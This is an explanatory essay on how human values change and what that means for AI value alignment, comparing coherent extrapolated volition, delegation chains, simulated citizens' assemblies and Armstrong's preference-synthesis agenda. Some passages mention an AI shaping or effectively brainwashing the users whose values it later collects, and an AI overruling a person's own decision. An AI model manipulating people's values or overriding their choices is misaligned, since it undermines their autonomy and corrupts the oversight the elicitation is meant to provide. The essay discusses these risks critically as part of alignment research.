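# Leaving moral growth to real people instead of simulated reflection

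## How human values change, and why that matters for AI design

Moral views change, both over a person's lifetime and over generations in a society. Most people can name a change they welcome, such as the turn against slavery, and another they regret. This matters for value alignment, the branch of AI research that tries to make AI systems act in line with what people value. There is no finished list of human values, so designers must take them from particular people at a particular time, and some of those people will later disagree with what they said.

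Designers mostly rely on elicitation, finding out what people value by asking them or observing their choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, probably the most common method, people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot, and developers then train it to give the kind of answer people chose. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, point out that the standard practice for moral questions is to elicit people's views only once. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, raise a deeper difficulty. Researchers usually make "human values" precise by treating them as preferences, but people construct their preferences from reasons and broader values. When the reasons change, the preferences change too, and it is then unclear what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with that person.

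The mathematics makes this easy to miss. The most common model of human choice in the field, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, gives the probability that someone picks option c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here U is a score for how much the person values each outcome, E[U(c)] is the score they can expect from choosing c, and β measures how reliably they choose what they value. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they get closer to always picking the option with the highest expected score. Suppose someone chooses one way in March and the opposite way in June. If U stays fixed, as it usually does, the formula can account for the difference only as unreliable choice, even if the person's values have changed.

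### Four reasons for a different answer

The new answer in June could have at least four explanations, and a designer would want to treat them differently.

A change in someone's values could be moral growth, meaning that their moral views have improved by some stated standard. Suppose a man has always laughed along at jokes about a colleague's stammer. The colleague tells him what meetings are like with a stammer, and he stops laughing and comes to think he was wrong. The standard here is that he now takes account of a harm he had overlooked.

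Value drift is a change in a person's values that happens without a good reason and that the person may not endorse. For example, a woman gives a tenth of her salary to charity at twenty-five and nothing at forty-five. Nobody argued her out of it, and she never decided to stop. Her friends changed, her house got bigger, and her standing order lapsed.

Sometimes people's answers change even though their values have not. Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney, and repeated six of the pairs within and across sessions spread over up to two weeks. Among the 404 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, the answer to an identical pair changed around 6 to 20 percent of the time, and more often when some considerations favored one patient and some favored the other. Not all of this change was random. Some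 participants seemed to weigh fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on, which could mean that they were bored or that they had worked out what mattered to them.

Someone can also change a person's views through manipulation, which bypasses their judgment. For example, a lonely man joins an online group whose organizers flatter him, tell him invented stories about a family on his street, and turn him against anyone who might contradict them. A year later, he thinks the family deserves to be driven out.

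All four look the same at first to whoever collects the answers, because in each case the person's reply differs from the last one. Asking the person to explain the change helps less than one might hope, since the man in the online group may sincerely say that he has grown.

### What would make a change an improvement

Musschenga and Meynen (2017), in *Moral Progress*, say that progress requires a later state that is better overall than the earlier one and causally linked to it. An architect who alters a design at random and happens to get a better house has made no progress in designing it. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell ask for more in their chapter *What Is Moral Progress?*. They argue that moral progress in the fullest sense either improves people's moral capacities or results from people exercising them. If theft falls in a town because the harvest was good, that is a moral improvement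 of a sort, but the townspeople have not become better moral judges. On this stricter view, an AI that simply replaced people's opinions with better ones would arguably not have helped them grow.

Both accounts still need a definition of "better". Moral realism offers one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. Moral growth then means getting closer to the facts, as estimates of the Earth's age got closer to the right figure. Michael Huemer, in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, argues that history is evidence for realism, because values have become more liberal over time and the best explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, also defends the idea of moral progress but argues that realism cannot account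 for it. Not everyone accepts that there is a trend to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on progress describes how the Enlightenment's confidence came to look naive after world wars, colonial conquest and environmental damage.

The other meaning suits people who think values are at least partly constructed from people's attitudes and the ways they reason about them. On this constructivist reading, growth is change that the person endorses by their own standards. This account relies heavily on meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. Someone who wants to become more generous, and does, has improved by a standard she already held. But standards change as well. The man in the online group endorses his new views by his new standards, but his old self would have been appalled. So a constructivist has to say whether the earlier or the later self's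 endorsement counts, and perhaps also consider how the change came about.

Designers can't wait for philosophers to settle whether moral facts exist or values are partly constructed, because changing values pose a problem for AI design either way. If there are moral facts, nobody can give an AI a verified list of them. The evidence is people's moral judgments, which contain errors that the people making them can't see; many defenders of slavery thought they were right. A realist may hope that a very capable AI would find the facts sooner than humans do, but someone would still have to decide whether to believe it when it disagreed with nearly everyone. If values are partly constructed, part of the answer doesn't exist until people have made up their minds, and an AI built before then still needs some basis for acting.

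### Idealization, near and far

Hardly anyone thinks an AI should serve people's views exactly as they state them. Idealization means replacing people's actual views with those they would hold under better conditions, such as more knowledge or more time to think. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives the standard simple example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him, and correcting that one fact is enough to know he would prefer box B.

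Other corrections concern a person's own motives. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes. He believes he is acting out of kindness, but he would reconsider if he saw how much bitterness he feels toward the people who wear them. Yudkowsky sorts such cases by distance from the present person. At short distance, people would readily agree with the result once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious. At long distance, their present selves would find it incomprehensible.

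Bounded idealization stays close to people's current values. It corrects factual errors and asks only brief "what if" questions that barely disturb the state of mind of the person answering. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, calls these one-step hypotheticals. The method's great advantage is that people can look at the result and judge whether it reflects their own values. Its drawback is that it leaves in place any mistake that would take years of argument to undo. Correcting a bigot's false beliefs, for example, may remove some of the bigotry, but probably not all of it.

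The long reflection is a proposal that humanity, once safe from immediate catastrophe, should deliberate about its values for an extended period before making irreversible decisions. Its conclusions might be very far from present opinion, and quite possibly incomprehensible to anyone alive today. But the people holding those views would have reached them through their own deliberation, and nobody would have to trust a prediction of what they would think. Simulated reflection is meant to save the time this would take by predicting or modeling the result, but it gives up the assurance that comes from people having actually deliberated.

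### Fixed targets and moving ones

If designers elicit people's values today, idealize them a little, and fix the result as the AI's target, today's errors become permanent policy. If an early nineteenth-century government had built such a system from respectable opinion, the system would have tirelessly enforced views that most people now find monstrous. Researchers call this general danger lock-in, a state in which a set of values or beliefs is so entrenched that it is very hard to revise.

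The natural remedy is re-elicitation, which means going back to actual people at later dates and updating the AI's target to match their views. But people's views can get worse, and the AI's target would then get worse with them. If a country came to accept torture after ten years of war and propaganda, an AI that followed its citizens' views would accept it too, even though every update accurately recorded what they thought.

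The same problem arises within a single life. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers someone deciding whether to become a parent who expects that having a child would change their values. He asks whether they should choose by the values they have now or by those they will have when they live with the result. Elsewhere, he proposes weighing the values of past, present and anticipated future selves together. A person can reasonably attempt this, but an AI's designers would have to choose the weights, and they cannot ask the future selves what they value.

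A mathematical model shows both sides of the dilemma in an unusually clean form. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study people who each rely on a personal AI assistant while social conditions change around them. The model represents a person's values as a point in space. At each step three things happen:

- The assistant moves its picture of the user's values a fraction λ of the way toward the values the user holds now.
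- The user's values move a fraction w of the way toward whatever values suit current conditions, as the user learns from experience.
- The user's values also move a fraction α of the way toward the assistant's picture of them, because a trusted assistant keeps reflecting the user's earlier views back.

The full model adds the influence of friends and some random wandering. Leave those out, let conditions shift by a steady amount v per step, and the equations settle into a constant gap between the user's values and the ones that suit the times:

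gap = (v / w) × (1 + α / λ)

Without an assistant, the gap would be v / w, since people always trail behind events. If the assistant's pull α equals its rate of updating λ, the gap doubles. If it updates ten times as strongly as it pulls, the gap grows by only a tenth. If it never updates (λ = 0), the user keeps falling further behind for as long as conditions keep moving. So far, this is a reason to ask users again frequently.

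It assumes, though, that it is good for values to change with the times. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift, and that where a society is eroding its human rights protections, a strong attachment to older values may protect people. In that case the gap in the formula is beneficial, and frequent updating shrinks it just as efficiently. They also propose a mechanism that weakens the assistant's influence whenever the user's values are far from the ones conditions call for. In simulation, it lets users recover from a sudden shock. But it relies on measuring the distance between the values people have and the values they ought to have, and nobody has that measurement outside a simulation. The researchers accept that a real system would have to use proxies.

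Nora Ammann's series *The Value Change Problem* turns the dilemma into a requirement that AI systems neither cause value change illegitimately nor prevent legitimate change. A change is legitimate if it comes about through an acceptable process, such as one the person directs, whatever views they end up with. This requirement seems right, but meeting it takes some way of telling which process is producing a change.

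### The main proposals and what divides them

There are four broad positions on what to do. The first is to compute moral growth in advance. An AI would work out people's extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more, thought faster and had developed further, and would serve that. The second is to work from people's present views, with limited idealization at most, and to ask real people again as they change. Armstrong's design includes the first part of this but not the second, because it builds its target from a person's preferences at around one moment. The third is to keep the large decisions open until people have had a long time to deliberate. The fourth is handoff, in which humans transfer most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, to AI systems that can reflect on morality themselves.

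Some of the disagreement is about what counts as growth. Anyone who agrees with Buchanan and Powell that people must exercise their own moral capacities will find a computed answer incomplete, however accurate it is. A moral realist who mainly wants to know the moral facts may not mind if a computer finds them.

Extrapolated volition and the long reflection both depend on deliberation improving people's moral views, the first in simulation and the second in real life. If thinking for longer mostly hardens the opinions people started with, or leads them to whatever conclusion the first clever argument happened to support, both proposals lose much of their appeal.

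A more pressing worry about re-elicitation is that an AI that talks to people every day could shape the views its designers later collect to guide it. Real moral change is also often slow. People may need years to change their minds and societies may need generations, but some decisions about powerful AI will have to be made sooner.

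## The case for computing moral growth in advance

If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligent AI, they too would have risked lock-in, since many of them thought slavery was natural. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses the Greeks to explain the problem facing the builders of such a system. The Greeks might have suspected that they were wrong about something, but they could not have listed their errors. Telling the AI to do "what is right" would not have helped either, because an AI needs a question it can compute.

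Extrapolated volition is supposed to be what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. If the ancient Greeks had asked an AI for theirs and it had answered correctly, their slaves might have gone free some two thousand years earlier.

Simulated reflection could spare people the wait for moral growth and the harm from the present generation's mistakes. It could also reduce outside pressure on the outcome. While real people rethink their morals, others can bribe, frighten or flatter them, and a government that wants a particular conclusion has years to influence them. A prediction can't be pressured in these ways, but whoever builds the simulation can tamper with it, so some of the danger would come from a smaller group of people.

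### Where the moral growth comes from

In 2004, Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He defined CEV through several short conditions that serve quite different purposes.

"Knew more" concerns facts, as when Fred learns which box holds the diamond, while "thought faster" concerns reasoning. Someone who plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week of thought, find a simpler way. Neither condition necessarily improves anyone's morals, since a cruel man with better information and more time to think may just become more efficient at being cruel.

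Most of the moral growth comes from two other conditions. One is that we "were more the people we wished we were". In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could read Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and invented the justification afterwards, but also that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become a person who doesn't hate. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so the AI concludes that his volition does not include killing Steve. Using Fred's own meta-preference as the standard makes the method respectful but also limits it, because if he were perfectly content with his hatred, this condition would give the AI little basis for discounting it.

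The other condition is that we "had grown up farther together". People improve partly by arguing with each other, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict how people would change together rather than alone. It would have to predict friendships, quarrels and social movements, including the social forces that make people kinder. A contented bigot, if he changed at all, would probably change through these interactions, because he would meet the people he despises. The AI could leave out influences that people would not want to count, such as Yudkowsky's example of the most appealing possible trash-talk TV show.

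He wanted this because he thought moral views had improved greatly over a few thousand years and probably had further to go. He was shocked by how recently Black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus. He wanted the AI to look far enough ahead to find the practices that people will one day condemn as they now condemn slavery. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

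Two further conditions let people shape the procedure itself. The AI should extrapolate people in the way they would wish, so Fred has a say in which of his desires count. It should also be able to rewrite or abandon the procedure if people would want that. Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic" for this reason. He meant it as a way to find out what humanity wants built, which might not be an AI at all.

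Yudkowsky thought coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) had a built-in way to correct moral mistakes that rival plans lacked. An AI built to follow four great moral principles has no way to correct them if the programmers chose the wrong four. Under CEV, if people would predictably be horrified by a rule later on, the AI changes the rule now.

### When the predictions disagree

People's extrapolated volitions may well disagree or be impossible to predict. Yudkowsky described two similar problems that could arise within a single person. He called unpredictability "spread". For example, there might be a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, and no way to narrow it down. He called self-contradiction "muddle", as when you might not want the banana if you got it, but would complain bitterly if you didn't.

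Where the future shows a lot of spread, the AI is supposed to leave options open and wait for people to decide. So even the most ambitious version of simulated reflection returns some questions to real people. If spread and muddle become too great, a young AI should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to settle disagreements between people by weighing how many hold a wish, how strongly they hold it and how clear it is, rather than by majority vote. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might then counter a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our very distant future selves will care enormously about cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to make people fill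 their lives with cheesecake now, but a decent reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

These rules are sensible, but Yudkowsky partly withdrew them in the same paper. He came to think that if the first version of the AI required so much agreement, people might never be able to replace a poor starting point with a better one. He moved the rules from the initial design to a list of things humanity might choose later.

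All of these precautions depend on the AI estimating its own uncertainty accurately. If its model wrongly predicts that everyone will come to agree, the predictions will show very little spread, so the precautions will not stop the AI. Arbital accordingly describes CEV as something to try only if you are extremely confident that you can align an AI on complicated targets. Even if the estimates are accurate, most serious moral questions may turn out to have a lot of spread. The AI would then leave those questions to us, and we would still have to wait for real people to work them out.

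### Delegating to a slightly wiser person

CEV requires one very long prediction. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, divided the process into short steps. They wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. Most of it is about getting an AI to say honestly what it knows, for example whether the people who look happy on a camera are really alive and well. In an appendix, they assume that this problem is solved and sketch how an AI could then pursue goals that its users do not yet understand.

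A person today cannot say what should happen in the distant future. She can say a good deal about the next 24 hours, and which of several possible people she would trust to make decisions after that. The AI considers various courses of action and the people who would exist under each. One candidate might be the version of her who exists tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight, and another the version who exists if it doesn't. She asks about both, learns that one of them missed a meal, and prefers the other. Usually she will choose a near-future version of herself, but she may choose someone else if she thinks they would decide more wisely. Then the process repeats:

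H₁ = the person she would most like to delegate to

Hₜ₊₁ = the person Hₜ would most like to delegate to

The living person makes only the first choice, and the AI has to predict what each later delegate would say. After many steps, it chooses the action it predicts the final delegate would like best. Because the world is uncertain, a full version would have each delegate choose a probability distribution over people instead of one person. Christiano and colleagues admit that this raises problems they have not worked out.

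The appeal is that nobody has to endorse a view they find incomprehensible. Each person in the chain judges only someone slightly wiser, even though the last person may be as strange to the first as a modern physicist would be to a medieval farmer.

The AI also has fairly little to predict. Christiano and colleagues do not think it could foresee distant people's opinions in any detail. It mainly has to keep people safe, gain resources and influence on their behalf, and wait until they have worked out what they want. Likewise, an ARC researcher writes in *How is ARC planning to use ELK* that the group's work "isn't a substitute for people deciding how they want to reflect". The chain of delegates defines a goal for an AI, and real people would still do most of the moral growing.

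The obvious danger is manipulation that nobody in the chain can see. In the report's example, a brilliant marketer who wants the universe full of paperclips picks a ten-second advertisement for you to watch. Five years later you devote your life to paperclips, and nothing in your deliberation looks wrong. But beforehand, you had no reason to prefer that advertisement to many others. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the AI look at all the versions of you who saw a different one and believe them when nearly all of them think the paperclip future is bad.

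They found a problem with this themselves. If most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, an average over all possible atmospheres would favor the conclusions of mad people, and the few sane people breathing normal air would look like victims of manipulation. They therefore propose a presumption in favor of conditions like those humans are adapted to. A similar problem seems to affect moral growth. In a society where nearly everyone accepts slavery, a person who becomes an abolitionist after meeting an escaped slave is also an outlier. Averaging could discard that insight along with the paperclips, and a presumption in favor of normal conditions would not restore it.

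### Simulated assemblies

Some kinds of simulated reflection do not require superintelligence. *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023) describes a version that a small team could build with language models. Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, started from the fact that chatbots face huge numbers of questions on which reasonable people disagree, such as what to tell someone who asks about abortion. Companies mostly settle these questions themselves. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models on a document called a constitution, which directly shapes how Claude behaves, according to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026).

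It would be fairer to ask a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who study a question, discuss it and reach a decision. An assembly could write a constitution, but it couldn't judge every example developers use in training, because a reasonably representative assembly costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and there may be millions of examples.

Leike therefore proposed recording real people as they deliberated, with AI assistants to look up facts for them, and training a language model to imitate them. Each participant would write a page or two about their upbringing, politics and firm convictions, and the model would learn to argue as someone with that background would. To answer a new question, developers would run many copies with different backgrounds, have them debate, and combine their conclusions by compromise or a vote. Leike estimated that even in 2023, one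 dollar could pay for a simulated deliberation that would take people dozens of hours. He imagined a button beside each chatbot answer that would let any user object and start such a debate.

The proposal's subtitle presents it as a step toward CEV, but the proposal leaves out the moral growth that CEV includes. Leike wanted the simulated participants to represent humanity as it is now. CEV would need them to revise their views over the years, but he chose to wait until real people had changed their minds, then record new deliberations and retrain the model. He accepted that this would limit moral progress to the pace of real people. He had good reasons to be cautious, because it was technically hard to get a model to change its mind during a debate as a person would. He also didn't know how to make simulated people better at deliberating without changing their values, since education tends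 to change real people's values too.

Leike also listed objections to his own plan, including that most people would never take part and that nobody could be blamed if a decision went badly. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) takes this kind of objection further and argues that democratic institutions serve some functions that language models cannot serve even in principle. If assemblies exist partly so that citizens can govern themselves, even a perfect prediction of their verdict would not serve that purpose. Leike's answer is that real people should always take part in important decisions, and that simulation is an approximation that takes fewer resources for all the others. That seems reasonable for deciding a chatbot's manners, but it offers little support for computing humanity's moral future, which is about as important as a decision could be.

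### Reflection might wander

CEV and the chain of delegates both depend on reflection leading to good values. Stuart Armstrong doubts that it would. A person who thinks for a very long time may be undergoing value drift, in which each small change makes another possible, until they happen on values that no longer change. Those values may be stable for reasons other than wisdom. For example, a woman who reflects for a thousand years and ends up convinced that only symmetry matters may have stopped there because a person who cares only about symmetry has no interest in listening to objections.

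Even a small risk of error at each handover could add up over the chain of delegates. Suppose each daily handover has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing an error that no later delegate repairs. After ten years, or 3,650 handovers, the chance that the chain has no such error is 0.999^3650, or about 3 percent.

Christiano and colleagues accept that small errors could make the process go badly wrong. They reply that ordinary life is the same sort of "bucket brigade", since each of us makes choices today that affect who we will be tomorrow, and we can only hope they turn out well. This is a fair point, and the arithmetic is also too pessimistic if people often notice and correct their errors. Still, ordinary life has some protection that a single chain lacks, because people die and their children, who grew up differently, disagree with them.

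Yudkowsky's spread gives a more direct answer. If reflection is a random walk, running the extrapolation many times from the same starting point should give many different results, and the AI would detect the disagreement and leave the question open. This should work against purely random wandering, but not against a bias that pushes every run the same way, such as a general human weakness for clever arguments or flattering conclusions. All the runs would then agree, and the AI would mistake this for convergence.

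Yudkowsky acknowledged that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable results. The programmers' initial choice of definition would then partly decide humanity's future, which he was trying to avoid. He hoped that one result would obviously be best, or that all the results would be much the same.

Armstrong's own design stops much earlier, at a person's present preferences, and he accepts that if the person is evil, the result will be evil too. Under that design, the Greeks would have kept their slaves unless their own preferences or better information gave them reason not to. So his objection does not show that stopping early is safer overall, and much depends on whether one is more afraid of drift or of keeping today's mistakes.

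### Whether an ideal adviser is possible, and why anyone should obey one

Moral philosophers debated idealization long before anyone planned to automate it. According to full-information theories, what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they knew everything relevant, including what it would be like to live each of the lives open to them. Some of the best objections to these theories also apply to extrapolated volition.

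David Sobel doubts that anyone could have all the necessary knowledge at once. An ideal adviser might have to compare life as a nun with life as a touring musician by living both. If she is a musician first, she enters the convent with memories that most nuns don't have, so she never learns what convent life is like for someone who has known nothing else. She could instead forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But then she has both the nun's contempt for touring and the musician's contempt for the convent, with no obvious way to decide between them.

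Sobel's argument is most damaging to a theory that needs one perfectly informed judge, but an AI designer might only need advice that is better than the person's unaided guess. People often make tolerable comparisons between careers without having tried both. Where the remembered lives really do lead to conflicting judgments, Yudkowsky would call the result muddled, and the AI should refrain from acting on it.

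Connie Rosati doubts that a fully informed version of a person would have authority over the actual person. Absorbing so much information would change a person's character as well as their beliefs, so the adviser might have quite different concerns from the person she is advising. It is unclear why a shy farmer should do what a brilliant stranger wants just because the stranger began as him. Yudkowsky shares some of this worry. He thinks a friend should not act on any volition that Fred would not readily agree with, and should accept Fred's decision if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He says this rule is for humans dealing with humans, because we are unreliable at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of running their lives. That leaves open whether a very reliable AI would be entitled to overrule Fred.

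One good reply to Rosati is to let the person choose the conditions. If the farmer would trust a version of himself who had traveled and read widely, but not one educated by a cult, then only the first has any authority over him. The chain of delegates applies this rule at every step, and CEV applies it by extrapolating people only as they would wish. But the result then depends heavily on the farmer's present judgment about whom to trust, which may contain the prejudice he needs to outgrow. He might, for example, trust only advisers who share his religion.

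David Enoch asks why anyone would idealize people's attitudes at all. It makes sense to prefer a thermometer that works properly, because there is a temperature for it to measure. A moral realist can defend idealizing in the same way, since on that view better-informed judges are more likely to find the moral facts. But if people's attitudes create values, there are no independent facts for ideal attitudes to reflect more accurately, and it is unclear why they should count for more than people's actual attitudes.

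In simple cases, idealizing Fred's wishes is convincingly justified because it helps him get what he already wants. He wants the diamond, so telling him where it is helps him get it. The same reasoning justifies idealizing Fred's wish to murder Steve reasonably well, because Fred already wants to be rid of his hatred. It is weaker for "had grown up farther together", which could give Fred goals that have no basis in his current attitudes. Someone who thinks values come from attitudes can justify that much idealization only if Fred wants to keep growing in ways he can't foresee. Many people probably do want this, but not everyone does, and those who do may want it only up to a point.

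### Experiences that nobody can judge beforehand

L. A. Paul argues that some experiences teach you something you could not have learned any other way and also change what you care about. In her best-known example, you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say it is wonderful and that you can't understand until you try. You cannot imagine the life well enough to judge it, and you know that the person who would be glad of the change is not quite the person who has to decide. Having a first child, losing a religion or going to war may be real cases of the same kind.

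A man may know all the statistics about dementia and still change his view of what old people deserve only after nursing his mother. Moral growth seems to depend on experiences like this fairly often. If so, an AI cannot produce the same change by adding facts to a model of the man and simulating his reflection.

The AI could try to learn from other people. Thousands of sons have nursed their mothers, and their views before and after are evidence of how his would change. The AI could use that evidence to predict the effect without him having to imagine the experience. This reply is quite strong for experiences that many people have had, but it is of little use for new ones, such as living for a thousand years or sharing a mind with another person. CEV would have to extrapolate through changes at least that large.

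The alternative is to simulate the experience in enough detail to find out. But a simulation that accurately reproduces years of caring for a dying parent might be a person who suffers. If so, the promise that nobody would be exposed to anything during the process would be false, and the designers would have to ask whether they may put thousands of such people through grief, war and persuasion to learn what the rest of us would think. They could avoid this by using cruder models, but the predictions would be less reliable.

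Even an accurate prediction that you would be glad to be a vampire does not settle whether you should become one. Your later self's approval is not enough, just as it was not enough in the case of the man in the online group.

### Growth that consists of deciding

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, challenges the idea that your idealized self could tell you what to value. He says this had been roughly his best guess about ethics, but three problems bothered him. The first is circularity, because you need some values to choose which kind of idealization to trust. The second is indeterminacy, since different kinds may give different answers with no basis for choosing between them. He calls the third problem passivity.

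Suppose a young doctor cannot decide whether to stay in a poor district or take a research post, and she asks an AI what her wisest self would value. That wisest self, if honest, might report that she came to value one life over the other partly because she chose it and stuck with it. In that case, there was no answer before the choice, and waiting for one would have been a mistake. Carlsmith concludes that people can't keep trying forever to approximate the self they would become, and often have to create themselves now.

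This is a serious problem for computing moral growth if values are at least partly constructed. An AI might predict what the doctor will choose, but if it acts on the prediction and she never chooses, it has removed the choice that would have made the answer hers. The objection is weaker for a moral realist, since the truth about how to live would not depend on the doctor's choice, although she might have several good lives to choose from.

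Yudkowsky saw part of this problem in 2004. He doubted that a grand unifying theory of morality exists, and wrote that we would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". He added that we can't ask our volitions for an answer if asking them is the only method we have. He proposed that the AI also extrapolate how we would make the decision. That works when the choice is predictable, as it may be for someone who has always hated cruelty and is about to learn how farmers raise chickens. Under his own rules, the AI should wait when the choice isn't predictable.

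Carlsmith also leaves room for a more modest use of simulated reflection. He thinks people can give different processes different amounts of authority, so they don't have to either obey a simulation or ignore it. An AI could tell a government that most of its citizens would probably come to regret a certain law and explain why, leaving the citizens to think it over. Such a warning would have been useful to the Greeks if some of them had been willing to listen. Using simulations to warn people would also fit Yudkowsky's view that predictions from distant future selves are better grounds for stopping something than for starting it.

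## The case for asking real people again as they change

Even an AI that only warned the ancient Greeks would have needed some values to act on while they thought about its warnings. The obvious source is what living people value now. In 2019, while at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, Stuart Armstrong published an unusually detailed research agenda for turning one person's preferences, at around one moment, into a goal for an AI. He gave the plan about a 10 percent chance of working, and a 95 percent chance that some of its ideas would be very useful to other approaches. Asking people again as they change extends this design.

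### Finding preferences in people's heads

Armstrong started from a proof, in a paper he co-wrote, that nobody can work out from behavior alone both what a person wants and how rational they are. Suppose a father always loses to his daughter at chess. He may be trying to win and playing badly, or he may be skillfully letting her win. His moves fit both explanations, so an observer has to assume something about his skill before learning anything about what he wants.

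Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in the mental models people use to think about a situation. In a partial preference, a person compares situations that differ in one respect and ignores nearly everything else. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone who would like to take a friend to a movie. Their mental model contains the movie, themselves and the friend, and almost anything else in the universe could change without affecting it. Each partial preference is also weighted by how strongly the person feels it.

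The AI then has to work out what the person's thoughts refer to, and Armstrong would test its interpretations by prediction. If a pattern of brain activity represents hunger, it should help predict when the person will eat. He thought an AI could partly do without brain scans, for example by relying on what people say when they have no reason to lie. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a sympathetic critique, suggests that this step may hide much of the difficulty, because the AI may need a general understanding of how humans interpret each other before it can extract even one partial preference. Language models have since become good at inferring what people mean, so this probably looks less daunting now than in 2019.

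### Asking very little

People have few preferences in mind at any moment. Someone hunting for their keys isn't thinking about animal rights, though they would have an opinion if a friend brought it up. One-step hypotheticals are meant to bring out such opinions. In *One-step hypothetical preferences*, Armstrong counts questions, emails, and things on a television in the background, as long as the prompt is short and leads the person to picture a situation and judge it. Such prompts can also raise new issues, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. Most people have never considered this, but they can do so without becoming someone else. Armstrong calls this "the very first tentative step of CEV".

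Ideally, the AI would know how a person would react to every short prompt they could have received in, say, a week, if that prompt had come first. Only one prompt can come first, so even with this method the AI has to predict the other reactions. But it only has to predict what someone would think this week about a prompt they could have heard this week, and researchers can check a sample of these predictions by asking people.

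Armstrong keeps the prompts short because asking can create preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review decades of evidence for this and conclude that "elicitation is itself an intervention". People like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, even though the probabilities are the same. Their preferences also depend on whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or price them. After choosing, people often value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, especially if they had no firm preference before.

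In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines an AI asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. If the AI could ask unlimited hypothetical questions, the answers would average about 5.5, but they would differ between morning, midday and evening, and the word "handmade" would change them too. The AI could then consider whether the morning or the evening self was more representative, and whether the person really cares about handmade things. In practice, Armstrong thinks the AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed and tainted the remaining answers, so it would have to learn these patterns from how the person values other objects.

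One reader objected that the first answers might be the tainted ones, since people's opinions usually get better when they think for longer. That is reasonable for someone thinking alone or with friends, but less convincing when the questioner is a very capable AI. Armstrong warned in *New circumstances, new values?* (2017) that a pleasant ten-minute conversation with such an AI could amount to brainwashing. People have fallen in love in less than ten minutes, and nobody knows how hard it is to make that happen on purpose.

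Keeping the questions short has a drawback, because conversations also produce moral growth. A short hypothetical question might never have changed the mind of the man who laughed at jokes about his colleague's stammer. But if the AI asks him again a year later, it can learn that he has changed without having caused the change. This is probably the best argument for combining Armstrong's short questions with re-elicitation, since each round of questions influences people very little and most of their growth happens between rounds.

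### Combining the answers

The AI now has a great many narrow preferences, some of which conflict. It groups similar ones and generalizes them, so that wanting a friend at the movies becomes part of a broader liking for company. It then puts them on a common scale. The one Armstrong was using in 2019 gives the best possible outcome a score of 1 and the average outcome a score of 0. Finally, it multiplies each score by the weight of the preference and adds the results:

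U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

Here u₁ measures how well an outcome satisfies one generalized preference, and w₁ is the weight of that preference. The utility function U gives every possible outcome a single score. Adding preferences together tends to produce compromises, because two preferences are rarely exact opposites. For example, Armstrong suggests that an altruist with murderous tendencies could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

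Armstrong makes an exception for preferences about what kind of person to be, such as wanting to believe only true things. He considers these more fragile, so by default the AI combines them in a way that keeps any of them from losing too much. The AI also gives less weight to opinions about very strange situations. One of his examples is a species bred to want to be slaves, although its members don't particularly enjoy it. People's ideas about slavery assume that slaves are unwilling, so their first reaction to this case may not mean much. Armstrong would rather avoid futures in which moral categories stop working, but he doesn't object to radical change in itself. For these purposes, he regards the world of *Star Trek* as an ordinary human one.

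Meta-preferences then adjust the weights. Someone may want a slice of cake and also want to be thin. If they would prefer to be a person who thinks of the long term, the second wish gains weight, though it need not win every time. A vague wish to live by some formal standard shouldn't automatically overrule a strong love for a particular person. Armstrong also arranges meta-preferences in levels, so that each one can affect only preferences at lower levels. Otherwise "I want a simple moral system", itself a simple preference, could keep increasing its own weight.

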